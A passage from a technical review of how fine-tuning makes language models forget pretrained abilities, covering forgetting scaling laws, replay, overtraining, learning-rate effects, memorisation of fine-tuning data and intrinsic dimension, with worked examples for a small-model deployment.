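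For each domain they used five amounts of text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens. They also varied replay, which means mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data. Each example came from the pretraining set with probability p, set to 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 or 5 percent. They did 1,500 fine-tuning runs in total.

In each run the loss on unseen text from the new domain first fell and then rose again, as the model began to memorise its training examples. Bethune and colleagues took the version of the model at the lowest point and measured its loss on pretraining text. They thus compared models when each had learned the new domain as well as it could, rather than after equal training or at equal performance. The rise in pretraining loss followed this formula:

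$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

- ΔL is the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning minus the loss before it, in nats.
- N is the number of parameters in the model. A larger α means that forgetting falls faster with size.
- D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens. More data means more forgetting, because the model takes more steps to reach its best point and drifts further from where it started.
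- p is the share of replayed text, and B measures how much the replay helps. The factor 1 + Bp multiplies N, so replay has the same effect in the formula as a larger model.
- A sets the overall scale for the domain.
- E is a rise of 0.05 or 0.06 nats that occurs at every size.

The constant E comes mostly from the change in learning rate and has little to do with the new domain. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, which lowers the loss a little further, and fine-tuning at a higher rate undoes part of that gain. Bethune and colleagues note that this happens even if the model continues to train only on pretraining text.

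### Working through the arXiv case

For arXiv papers, the fitted values are α = 0.74, β = 0.30, A = 1523, B = 544 and E = 0.06, with D and N as plain counts of tokens and parameters. With 3 million tokens of papers and no replay, D^β is about 88. For the 41M model, N^α is about 430,000, so the size-dependent term is 1523 × 88 / 430,000, or 0.31 nats. For the 1.27B model, N^α is about 5.5 million, and the term is 0.02 nats.

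With 1 percent replay, 1 + Bp equals 6.44, so the 41M model forgets as much as a model of about 264M parameters would without replay. Its size-dependent term falls to 0.08.

| Model size | Size-dependent term, no replay | With 1% replay | Total rise, no replay | Total rise, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41M | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 109M | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 334M | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
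| 665M | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1.27B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The published exponents have only two decimals, and rounding could change the size-dependent terms by up to a fifth, but the pattern is still clear. The size-dependent term is 13 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest, but the total rise is only 4.4 times larger because both totals include the same 0.06 nats. Increasing model size from 41M to 334M parameters reduces the rise by 0.24 nats, while a further increase to 1.27B reduces it by only about 0.04 more.

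Size helps more in some domains than in others. The next table applies each domain's fitted values to 3 million tokens and again leaves out E.

| Fine-tuning text | α | 41M, no replay | 1.27B, no replay | 41M, 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (OpenWebText2) | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Emails (Enron) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Wikipedia | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Computer code (GitHub) | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
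| Mathematics problems | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| arXiv papers | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Books (PG-19) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the term falls by a factor of 3 for web pages and 16 for books. Forgetting can be small even when α is low. Web pages have the lowest α, but they resemble the pretraining text, so even the 41M model forgets little. Mathematics problems, which look very different from ordinary web text, cause the most forgetting in the 41M model.

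### How strong the evidence for the law is

The formula fits closely, with an average error of 0.49 percent. Bethune and colleagues also fitted it using only the three smaller models and at most 3 million tokens, then predicted the results for the two larger models on 9 and 30 million tokens. The average error of these predictions was 0.83 percent.

These percentages are less impressive than they look because they are shares of the whole pretraining loss rather than of the rise. If the loss is 3 nats, an error of 0.83 percent is 0.025 nats, which is as large as the entire size-dependent term for the 1.27B model in the arXiv example. A formula that ignored each model's loss before fine-tuning still had an error of only 1.05 percent. The fit is good evidence that small models forget much more than the largest one, but weaker evidence about the exact shape of the curve near 1B.

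The training recipe also varied with model size. Each model was fine-tuned at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining learning rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. Lower fine-tuning rates reduce forgetting, as Marek and colleagues confirmed, so part of the apparent effect of size may come from the larger models' lower rates. Another part may come from the amount of pretraining text, since the largest model had seen 100 billion tokens and the smallest only 5 billion.

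### One percent replay

The paper's most practical result is that replay needs very little pretraining data. In one run with 1 percent replay, the model reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, using only about 600,000 tokens of replayed pretraining text. The loss on the new domain hardly changed. When fine-tuning data was scarce, replay improved that loss, most of all in small models, probably because it slowed memorisation of the few examples.

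*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found a similar benefit with larger shares of generic text. Replaying the best share was as effective as having 1.87 times as much data for instruction following, 1.49 times for mathematics and 1.09 times for code.

Replay does not remove the constant E, so the 41M model's pretraining loss still rises by 0.14 nats in the arXiv example. The replayed text also needs some variety. When the researchers replayed only a small stock of pretraining text during long fine-tuning, the model overfitted that text and forgot more. Developers rarely release their pretraining data, but text generated by the model can be replayed instead.

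*Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) fitted curves to models of 99M to 6B parameters that trained on several datasets in turn. Without replay, the final average loss across all the datasets was 3.23 nats for the 99M model and 1.47 for the 6B. A larger model has a lower loss even before it forgets anything, so this gap is not strong evidence that larger models forget less. A better measure of forgetting is the final loss minus the loss just after the model learned each dataset. For the 99M model, that difference was 0.43 nats without replay and 0.21 with 50 percent replay.

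### A law that is not about model size

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) reports that forgetting increases with the number of parameters trained during fine-tuning. The experiments all used Llama 2 7B Chat, varying the LoRA rank from 8 to 256 and the number of training steps up to 260. They therefore don't show whether forgetting grows with model size, although people sometimes cite the paper as evidence that it does.

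The mistake is easy to make because N stands for model size in the law of Bethune and colleagues but for training steps in Kalajdzievski's. Kalajdzievski also calls the 7B model with a rank-8 adapter "the smallest model", and comments on why larger models forget more, though that finding comes from *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, not from Kalajdzievski's own experiments.

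| Law | What it predicts | Sizes tested | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Loss on the new task | 1B to 16B | Model size, fine-tuning data, pretraining data, added parameters |
| Lin and colleagues | Loss on the new task | 100M to 7B, each fitted separately | Fine-tuning data |
| Bethune and colleagues | Rise in loss on pretraining text | 41M to 1.27B | Model size, fine-tuning data, replay |
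| Kalajdzievski | Drift from the original model's predictions | 7B only | LoRA rank, training steps |

The paper's main finding is that forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, across ranks and training lengths. Kalajdzievski measured forgetting by how badly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's next-token choices on Wikipedia text. For every 0.1 nats of improvement on the new data, forgetting rose by about 0.17 nats when the model was trained on a set of instructions and 0.11 nats when it was trained on recent news articles. A lower rank reduced forgetting mainly because the model learned less.

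After 200 training steps on the instructions, the model's accuracy on a set of science questions had fallen only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, but its answers differed from the original model's on about a third of them. The original model also refused more harmful requests, 32 out of 50. After fine-tuning at rank 8, the version trained on news refused 24 and the one trained on instructions refused 16.

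Adding trainable parameters to a fixed model and choosing a larger model can thus have opposite effects on forgetting. Kalajdzievski found that adding trainable parameters increased forgetting, while Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less, even though they also learned the new text better.

### Larger models memorise more of the fine-tuning data

If a model has memorised a customer's support ticket, someone who types the beginning of the ticket may get the rest, including any name, address or account number in it. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, measured how this risk changes with model size. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters for one pass over a million short pieces of text. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a piece and checked whether it produced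 the next 50 exactly. They excluded pieces that the model could complete before fine-tuning.

The share of memorised pieces grew as a power of model size, N^b.

| Fine-tuning text | b | 95% interval | Increase for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 0.39 | 0.15 to 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Computer code | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.72 | 2.7 times |
| Web text | 0.83 | 0.74 to 0.92 | 6.8 times |

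Chatbot conversations are the closest of these to support tickets. The 1.5B model memorised nearly 5 percent of them after a single pass. The fitted exponent implies that an 8B model would memorise about 2.2 times as many as a 1B model, though the interval runs from 1.4 to 3.7 times. The intervals are wide because the fit uses five model sizes, with only one run each at 7B and 14B. The larger models memorised most of what the smaller ones did, and more. The 14B model reproduced 93 to 95 percent of the pieces that the 0.5B model did.

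Larger models can therefore forget less of the old text while memorising more of the new, so they are not always the safer choice for private data. Greater capacity could explain both results.

Some of the larger models' advantage on new data may come from learning its exact wording. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that exact reproduction of fine-tuning data grew with model size with an exponent of 0.27, compared with only 0.11 for recall under rephrased questions. Part of that gap may be an artefact, since exact reproduction was already close to its maximum at 7B. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference for LoRA across five Qwen2.5 sizes, where loss on text like the training data improved with an exponent of 0.25, compared with 0.08 to 0.15 for results on other kinds of test.

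Filtering the data can reduce the risk of memorisation. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which training examples a model would memorise, using only measurements from the model before fine-tuning. Removing the riskiest 10 percent of the conversations cut memorisation in the 1.5B model from 4.9 to 2.9 percent, and the same step for code cut it from 3.7 to 1.9 percent. The model's ability to predict new text of the same kind barely declined.

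### Applying the forgetting law to today's small models

The forgetting law can give a prediction for the support-desk company, although the company's models differ greatly from those used to fit the law. Suppose that its 2,000 tickets contain 300 tokens each, or 600,000 in total, and that the law's fit for the Enron emails applies to them. The size-dependent term is 0.04 nats for the 1B Llama and 0.02 for an 8B model. Adding the constant for emails, 0.05, gives total rises in loss of 0.09 and 0.07. With 1 percent replay, the 1B model's total would fall to 0.06, slightly below that of the 8B model without replay. The law therefore predicts that using the 8B model instead of the 1B would reduce forgetting only slightly, and that adding replay would reduce it at least as much.

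The size of the 1B Llama and the amount of data are within the range of the experiments, but the pretraining is not. The model was pretrained on about 7,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 100 in the experiments. Marek and colleagues found that longer pretraining makes a model of a given size forget more, so the law may underestimate forgetting in both Llamas. The underestimate may be larger for the 1B, which had nearly four times as many pretraining tokens per parameter as the 8B. In that case, the real gap in forgetting between the two models would be wider than 0.02 nats.

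Bethune and colleagues also used full fine-tuning on plain text, with models that had no instruction training. The company would probably use LoRA on a model that already follows instructions and refuses some requests. A formula for loss on web text does not cover how much the model would forget of those behaviors.

Tests on released models do not show the steady benefit from size that the scaling law would suggest. *RL's Razor* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 3B, 7B and 14B on science questions. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off between gains on the new task and losses elsewhere was the same at every size. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models forgot more in a few. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* found more forgetting in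 larger models.

These studies measured performance on tasks rather than loss on pretraining text, so they do not refute the law directly. Pretraining loss does not reliably predict task performance even without fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts at such predictions and found that simple linear laws fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases.

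## Models pretrained for the comparison: spare capacity and overtraining

Researchers who pretrain their own models can control both model size and the amount of pretraining text. In their experiments, larger models forget less, but a model of a given size forgets more the longer it was pretrained. Some of the fragility that people attribute to small size may therefore come from the very long pretraining that small open-weight models usually get.

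### Models that start from the same loss

Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English web text and fine-tuned them on Spanish web text. In one set of runs, they stopped pretraining every model at the same English loss, then fine-tuned each to the same Spanish loss. The larger models forgot less English. In a second experiment, they pretrained models on general web text and fine-tuned them on mathematical text, using many combinations of model size and pretraining length. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones again forgot less.

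The larger models reached the same loss with less text, so their advantage could come from their size, their shorter pretraining or both.

Two other experiments help to separate the effect of size from that of tokens per parameter. Bethune and colleagues gave every model about 100 tokens per parameter, and the larger models still forgot less, although they also started from a lower loss. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues kept the size at 6M parameters and varied the amount of pretraining, and the models pretrained for longer forgot more. So size and tokens per parameter both seem to matter, at least in models this small.

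### When a small model is full

Marek and colleagues explain both results in terms of spare capacity. A model can store only so much information, and pretraining gradually uses up that capacity. Once the model is nearly full, it can learn something new only by overwriting something old.

They illustrate this with two 6M models. One was pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, about 120 million in total, and the other on 17,000 per parameter, about 100 billion. They fine-tuned both on Spanish with a penalty for forgetting. The first model's Spanish improved with no loss of English. The second began with better English, but every improvement in its Spanish made its English worse. Changing the strength of the penalty only changed how much English it lost and how much Spanish it gained.

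Marek and colleagues cite estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 6M-parameter model could hold 1.5 to 3 megabytes, while 100 billion tokens of text take up several hundred gigabytes. The model can keep only the most useful patterns in the text, and a second language adds many more.

The same arithmetic gives a different result for the company with 2,000 support tickets. The 1B Llama could store roughly 2.5 to 4.9 billion bits. The tickets contain about 600,000 tokens, and at a loss of 2.5 nats, each token carries about 3.6 bits that the model can't already predict. Memorising every ticket word for word would therefore take about 2.2 million bits. That is less than 0.1 percent of the model's capacity, so even a completely full model would need to overwrite very little of what it had stored.

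So if the 1B model forgets a lot after training on the tickets, lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. More likely, training changes the weights in ways that damage old abilities but aren't needed to learn the tickets. The calculation is rough, because training may not overwrite the least useful information first. But experiments on factual errors after fine-tuning are also evidence against limited capacity as the cause of those errors.

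The direct evidence for the capacity account is also limited to very small models. Most of the models Marek and colleagues trained had 46M parameters or fewer. The researchers inferred how much of a model's capacity was used from its size and pretraining loss, without measuring the information stored in it.

### Replay with text the model wrote itself

In the experiment with mathematical text, replay reduced forgetting far more than greater size did. Marek and colleagues added a second term to the training objective:

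$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}$$

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new data, and λ sets how heavily to penalise forgetting. The replay term can be the ordinary loss on old text, but a different measure usually worked better. At each position in the old text, it compares the probabilities from the original model, p, with those from the model in training, q:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{x} p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

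The sum runs over every possible next token x. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" 0.1, and fine-tuning shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or about 0.23 nats. It would be zero if the probabilities had not changed. With λ = 10, this penalty removed most of the forgetting at every size, although larger models still forgot slightly less at a given pretraining loss.

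Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205M-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics while replaying text the model had generated itself. This limited forgetting about as well as replaying real pretraining text did. LoRA without replay learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, so it is not a substitute for replay.

They also tried the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of the company's smaller candidate. They trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. To obtain replay text, they gave the original model only the marker that opens a document and let it generate text from there. The output resembled pretraining data and included the start of a medical trial report, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code.

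Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Adding the KL penalty on the self-generated text prevented almost all of that drop. Text from the training data of another model, OLMo 3, worked as well with the KL penalty. But training on the OLMo text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn another kind of text.

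Despite its very long pretraining, the 1B Llama learned a new programming language, Verilog, with almost no measured loss of knowledge, so it evidently had room for the new material. This is encouraging for users of small models, but the three knowledge tests would not have detected every kind of damage, such as a change in which requests the model refuses.

### More pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

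Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give a larger-scale warning about long pretraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They used OLMo-1B, whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned six of these checkpoints, pretrained on 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, to follow instructions, and searched for the learning rate that gave each one the best instruction-following score.

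Before fine-tuning, every extra stretch of pretraining improved the model. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations, the checkpoint pretrained on about 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Its score was up to 3 percent lower on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges the answers, and about 2 percent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

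Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drop was only 2 or 3 percent. The effect also depended on the task. When they trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, its performance on images kept improving with longer pretraining, while some of its other abilities declined.

They saw no such decline in a 7B OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. A 7B model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio, so this result doesn't show that larger models avoid the decline.

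### Testing sensitivity with random noise

To find out why longer pretraining could do harm, Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15M, 30M and 90M parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Instead of fine-tuning the models, they made a simpler change, adding a small random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every weight. They then measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. The noise had the same typical size for every amount of pretraining.

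The same noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. It can turn a better model into a worse one, as these invented figures show:

| Pretraining tokens | Loss before noise | Rise caused by noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 3.60 | 0.05 | 3.65 |
| 16 billion | 3.45 | 0.09 | 3.54 |
| 32 billion | 3.35 | 0.16 | 3.51 |
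| 64 billion | 3.29 | 0.28 | 3.57 |
| 128 billion | 3.25 | 0.45 | 3.70 |

Each doubling of pretraining improves the original model by less than the one before, while the damage from noise grows by more each time. The noisy model gets better up to 32 billion tokens, then gets worse because the added damage exceeds the improvement. Smaller changes to the weights delay this turning point. With half as much noise, each rise in loss it causes would be about a quarter as large, and the loss after noise would keep falling until 64 billion tokens.

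The paper also derives this pattern mathematically for a very simple network, in which two d by d matrices multiplied together must reproduce a target matrix. Training picks up the target's components one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If the n-th component has strength σₙ and the noise in each weight has variance γ², learning that component changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

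$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2$$

The first term is the increase in loss from noise, which the weights that represent the component amplify. The second term is the benefit of having learned the component. If 2dγ² is 0.5, a component of strength 2 changes the loss by 1 − 4 = −3, a large improvement. A component of strength 0.3 changes it by 0.15 − 0.09 = 0.06, so the noisy network would have a lower loss without it. Late in pretraining, only weak components remain to be learned. Real language models are far more complicated, but they too probably learn the most common patterns first and then make small refinements over a long period of pretraining.

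Longer pretraining may also make fine-tuning results less consistent. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied how much small disturbances during training change the resulting model. Longer pretraining made fine-tuning more stable for small vision models, but could make it less stable in tests on BERT and OLMo checkpoints.

### Why the learning rate matters

Fine-tuning moves the weights in a chosen direction, whereas noise moves them at random, but a similar calculation applies. For small changes, forgetting depends on how far the weights move and how sharply the pretraining loss curves upward in that direction:

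$$\text{rise in pretraining loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{distance moved})^2 \times \text{curvature}$$

Researchers call a model with high curvature "sharp" and one with low curvature "flat". Springer and colleagues found that the distance moved was roughly proportional to the fine-tuning learning rate and did not depend on the length of pretraining. So if the curvature doubles, the learning rate must fall by about 29 percent to keep the amount of forgetting the same.

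Whether overtraining does harm depends on whether the model can still learn the new task at a lower learning rate. If the best rate for the task falls quickly as pretraining gets longer, both old and new abilities keep improving. If it falls slowly, the new task may still benefit while old abilities suffer. If it doesn't fall at all, both can get worse.

All three outcomes are possible in practice. Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate of their 30M models for each of six datasets. With enough pretraining, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting general web text for four of the datasets, including mathematics and code, and worse at the new task itself for two. A learning rate below the best one for the task could reduce the forgetting, but the model then learned the task less well.

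The formula is only a guide, because its accuracy varies. Springer and colleagues found that it underestimated the damage from large changes to the weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) used similar small models but found that it usually overestimated the damage (*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*).

### Is the amount of text to blame?

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single pretraining run in which the learning rate fell over time, as it does in most pretraining. The later checkpoints had therefore seen more text and trained at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling rate causes much of the sensitivity to fine-tuning.

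Their argument starts from a known limit on how sharply the loss can curve where training settles. For a single weight x with a loss of ½hx², where h is the curvature, the slope is hx, so a training step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If ηh is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, so training can settle only where h is below 2/η. That means a curvature below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, and below 200 at 0.01. As the rate falls during pretraining, the model can therefore settle in much sharper places. Nobody has proved that the limit applies in this form to large language models, which are trained with more complicated methods.

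Rofin and colleagues looked for the effect in two released models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B. The developers of both kept the learning rate constant for much of pretraining and lowered it towards the end. Sharpness, measured with a noise test much like Springer's, stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. For SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Before then, a long stretch of extra text had done little harm by itself. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation does not prove that the falling rate was the cause.

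The amount of text may still matter. Springer and colleagues trained their own small models with learning rates that all ended at zero, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of low rates.

Rofin and colleagues also show why the learning rate matters in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four 1B models at various rates and found that, at equal training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability. A higher rate means larger steps. Doubling the size of a step doubles the change in the model's internal representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss, because the larger step partly overshoots. Suppose a small step cuts the loss by 0.10 and shifts the representations by one unit, while a step twice as large cuts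 the loss by 0.15 and shifts them by two units. Cutting the loss by 0.30 then takes either three small steps, which shift the representations by three units, or two large steps, which shift them by four.

This is evidence that capacity isn't the complete explanation, since the models trained at different learning rates had the same number of parameters and had learned the training data equally well. Marek and colleagues found something similar in pretraining. Their 6M-parameter models all reached a loss of 3.2 nats on English, but those pretrained at higher learning rates forgot less when they later learned Spanish.

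Low learning rates make fine-tuning slower, however. Marek and colleagues found that below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. Replay allowed them to use a high rate with little forgetting, which made training much faster.

### Pretraining recipes that make models easier to fine-tune

If lowering the learning rate during pretraining makes models fragile, developers could keep it constant. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using 1B and 8B models built like Meta's Llama models. They compared a constant rate with three common ways of lowering it, then fine-tuned every model to follow instructions, searching for the best fine-tuning rate each time. The table compares the constant-rate models with the best of the others on each measure.

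| Model and pretraining | Pretraining loss | Benchmark points before fine-tuning | Benchmark points after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8B | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens plus a second stage of 500 billion | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant-rate model was worse before fine-tuning and better after it. The gains are small, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily come from the choice of seed, but the pattern held in all four comparisons. In the basic setup, the larger model benefited at least as much as the smaller one. The models with falling rates were two to three times as sharp as those with constant rates. Yano and colleagues measured final performance on instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness, so their results do not show directly how much each model forgot.

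Watts and colleagues did measure forgetting. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, a way of finding weights that still work well after small changes. Each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

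In a 60M-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, the method reduced forgetting from fine-tuning on code. When both models were fine-tuned to the same loss, pretraining loss rose by 0.1 with the method, compared with 0.5 after ordinary pretraining. The benefit grew with the length of pretraining, as expected if the method counteracts overtraining. At 800 tokens per parameter, the benefit was larger in the 60M and 150M models than in the 20M model, so the problem does not seem to disappear with size, at least up to 150M.

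A higher peak learning rate in pretraining and a shorter period of lowering the rate at the end also helped, and both changes take less compute. The settings that gave the lowest pretraining loss did not give the least forgetting. For example, pretraining loss was lowest when the rate was lowered over the last 20 percent of training, but forgetting was lowest with 5 percent, the shortest period tested.

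Watts and colleagues then took OLMo-2-1B after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it for another 50 billion, using either the standard recipe or the sharpness-aware one. Before fine-tuning, the two versions scored 43.2 and 42.9 on a set of benchmarks. The sharpness-aware version lost 31 percent less than the standard one when fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset, 22 percent less on another and 35 percent less on a set of instructions. It also lost 40 percent less when its weights were compressed to 4 bits each, a common way to run small models on cheap hardware. A fairly short extra stage of training can make an overtrained 1B model more robust, but it takes far more computation than fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

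Weight decay, a pretraining setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, also matters. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that stronger weight decay led to larger gains from fine-tuning, sometimes even when it made the pretrained model worse. Developers who choose settings by pretraining loss alone may therefore end up with models that are harder to adapt.

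### How overtrained are today's small models?

The next table compares models from these experiments with released models, using the sizes and token counts that Meta, Google, Liquid AI and Alibaba have published.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, no decline seen | 3 trillion | about 430 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | about 2,000 |
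| OLMo-1B, where the decline began | 2.5 trillion | about 2,500 |
| 60M model of Watts and colleagues | 192 billion | 3,200 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | up to 9 trillion | about 7,300 |
| 6M model of Marek and colleagues | 100 billion | about 17,000 |
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 28 trillion | about 24,000 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 |

Llama 3.2 1B has about three times the ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters at which OLMo-1B began to decline, LFM2.5 1.2B has nearly ten times and Qwen3 0.6B has 24 times. The 8B Llama is slightly below that level. If the 1B Llama forgets more than the 8B, its pretraining may be part of the reason.

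The table can't show how large that part is, because fine-tuning doesn't start to go wrong at a fixed ratio. In Springer's experiments the turning point depended on the dataset and the learning rate, and work by Rofin and colleagues suggests it also depends on when the developer lowered the pretraining learning rate. The 1B Llama is also a special case, because Meta cut it down from a larger model. A high ratio is not a good reason to reject a model either. Longer pretraining usually makes a small model better before fine-tuning, and in OLMo-1B the damage from fine-tuning cancelled only part of that gain.

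A company can't redo a model's pretraining, but it can look for a checkpoint saved before the developer lowered the learning rate. SmolLM3 and Apertus have public checkpoints from partway through pretraining. Such a checkpoint would start out weaker and would still need training to follow instructions, so this is worthwhile only for a team with the data and skill to do that training.

Replay, which mixes pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, is easier. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of OLMo-1B checkpoints with two gentler methods: replay with a fixed share of pretraining text, and a gradual shift from the pretraining objective to the new one. Both reduced the harm from overtraining and kept strong performance on the new task. The company could try replay on either Llama without access to Meta's data by using text the model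 generates itself.

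## Theory and weight-perturbation tests: why size might help

Limited storage capacity is one possible reason fine-tuning might harm small models more. Larger models may also need a simpler change to learn a task, have more good solutions close to their starting weights, change their internal features less as they learn, or keep different tasks further apart. Fairly good evidence shows that larger models are easier to adapt, but the evidence that any of these mechanisms makes them forget less comes mostly from small image classifiers.

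### How few numbers it takes to learn a task

Full fine-tuning of a 1B model adjusts a billion numbers, but most tasks seem to need far fewer. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many are enough. They kept the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of d numbers, v, which a fixed random matrix P spread across all the weights:

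$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pv$$

The list v starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. If d is 2, training can move the model only within a plane, and the two numbers in v set how far it moves along each of two random directions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which training reaches 90 percent of the score from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning scores 85, the threshold is 76.5.

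The table shows results for MRPC, the small task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and QQP, a similar task with 363,000 question pairs.

| Model | Numbers needed, MRPC | Numbers needed, QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-large | 207 | 774 |

The larger version of each model needed fewer numbers when training could also adjust the strength of the change in each layer. Without that option, BERT-large needed more numbers than BERT-base on MRPC, 2,493 compared with 1,861. But the general trend also held across more than a dozen released models of different sizes. Those models also differed in pretraining, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to run the better experiment, which would vary only size.

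Geometry suggests why a larger model might need fewer numbers. Suppose a task imposes k independent conditions on the weights. In a three-dimensional room, the points that meet one condition form a flat sheet, which a random line will almost always hit. The points that meet two conditions form a line, which a random line will almost always miss but a random plane will almost always hit. In general, a random d-dimensional slice meets the solutions once d reaches k. The intrinsic dimension is thus a rough count of what the pretrained model still lacks for the task. For example, a model that already represents whether two sentences mean the same thing only has to learn to output that.

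As with LoRA, however, a change that takes few numbers to describe can still alter every weight and do harm. Intrinsic dimension measures how easily a model learns, but it doesn't measure what the model loses. Ease of learning and retention can even move in opposite directions. When Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-base model themselves, the intrinsic dimension of six tasks kept falling throughout pretraining. In Springer's experiments with OLMo-1B, which had a far longer pretraining run, more pretraining eventually made the results of fine-tuning worse.

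### Training 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on newer models. They reduced LoRA to a handful of trained numbers shared across layers, and trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours the correct ones. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

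| Model | Numbers trained | Score before | Score after | Score after full fine-tuning | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 16 | 32.7 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| 7B | 13 | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| 3B | 504 | 32.7 | 46.1 | 48.0 | 88% |
| 7B | 392 | 40.3 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 95% |

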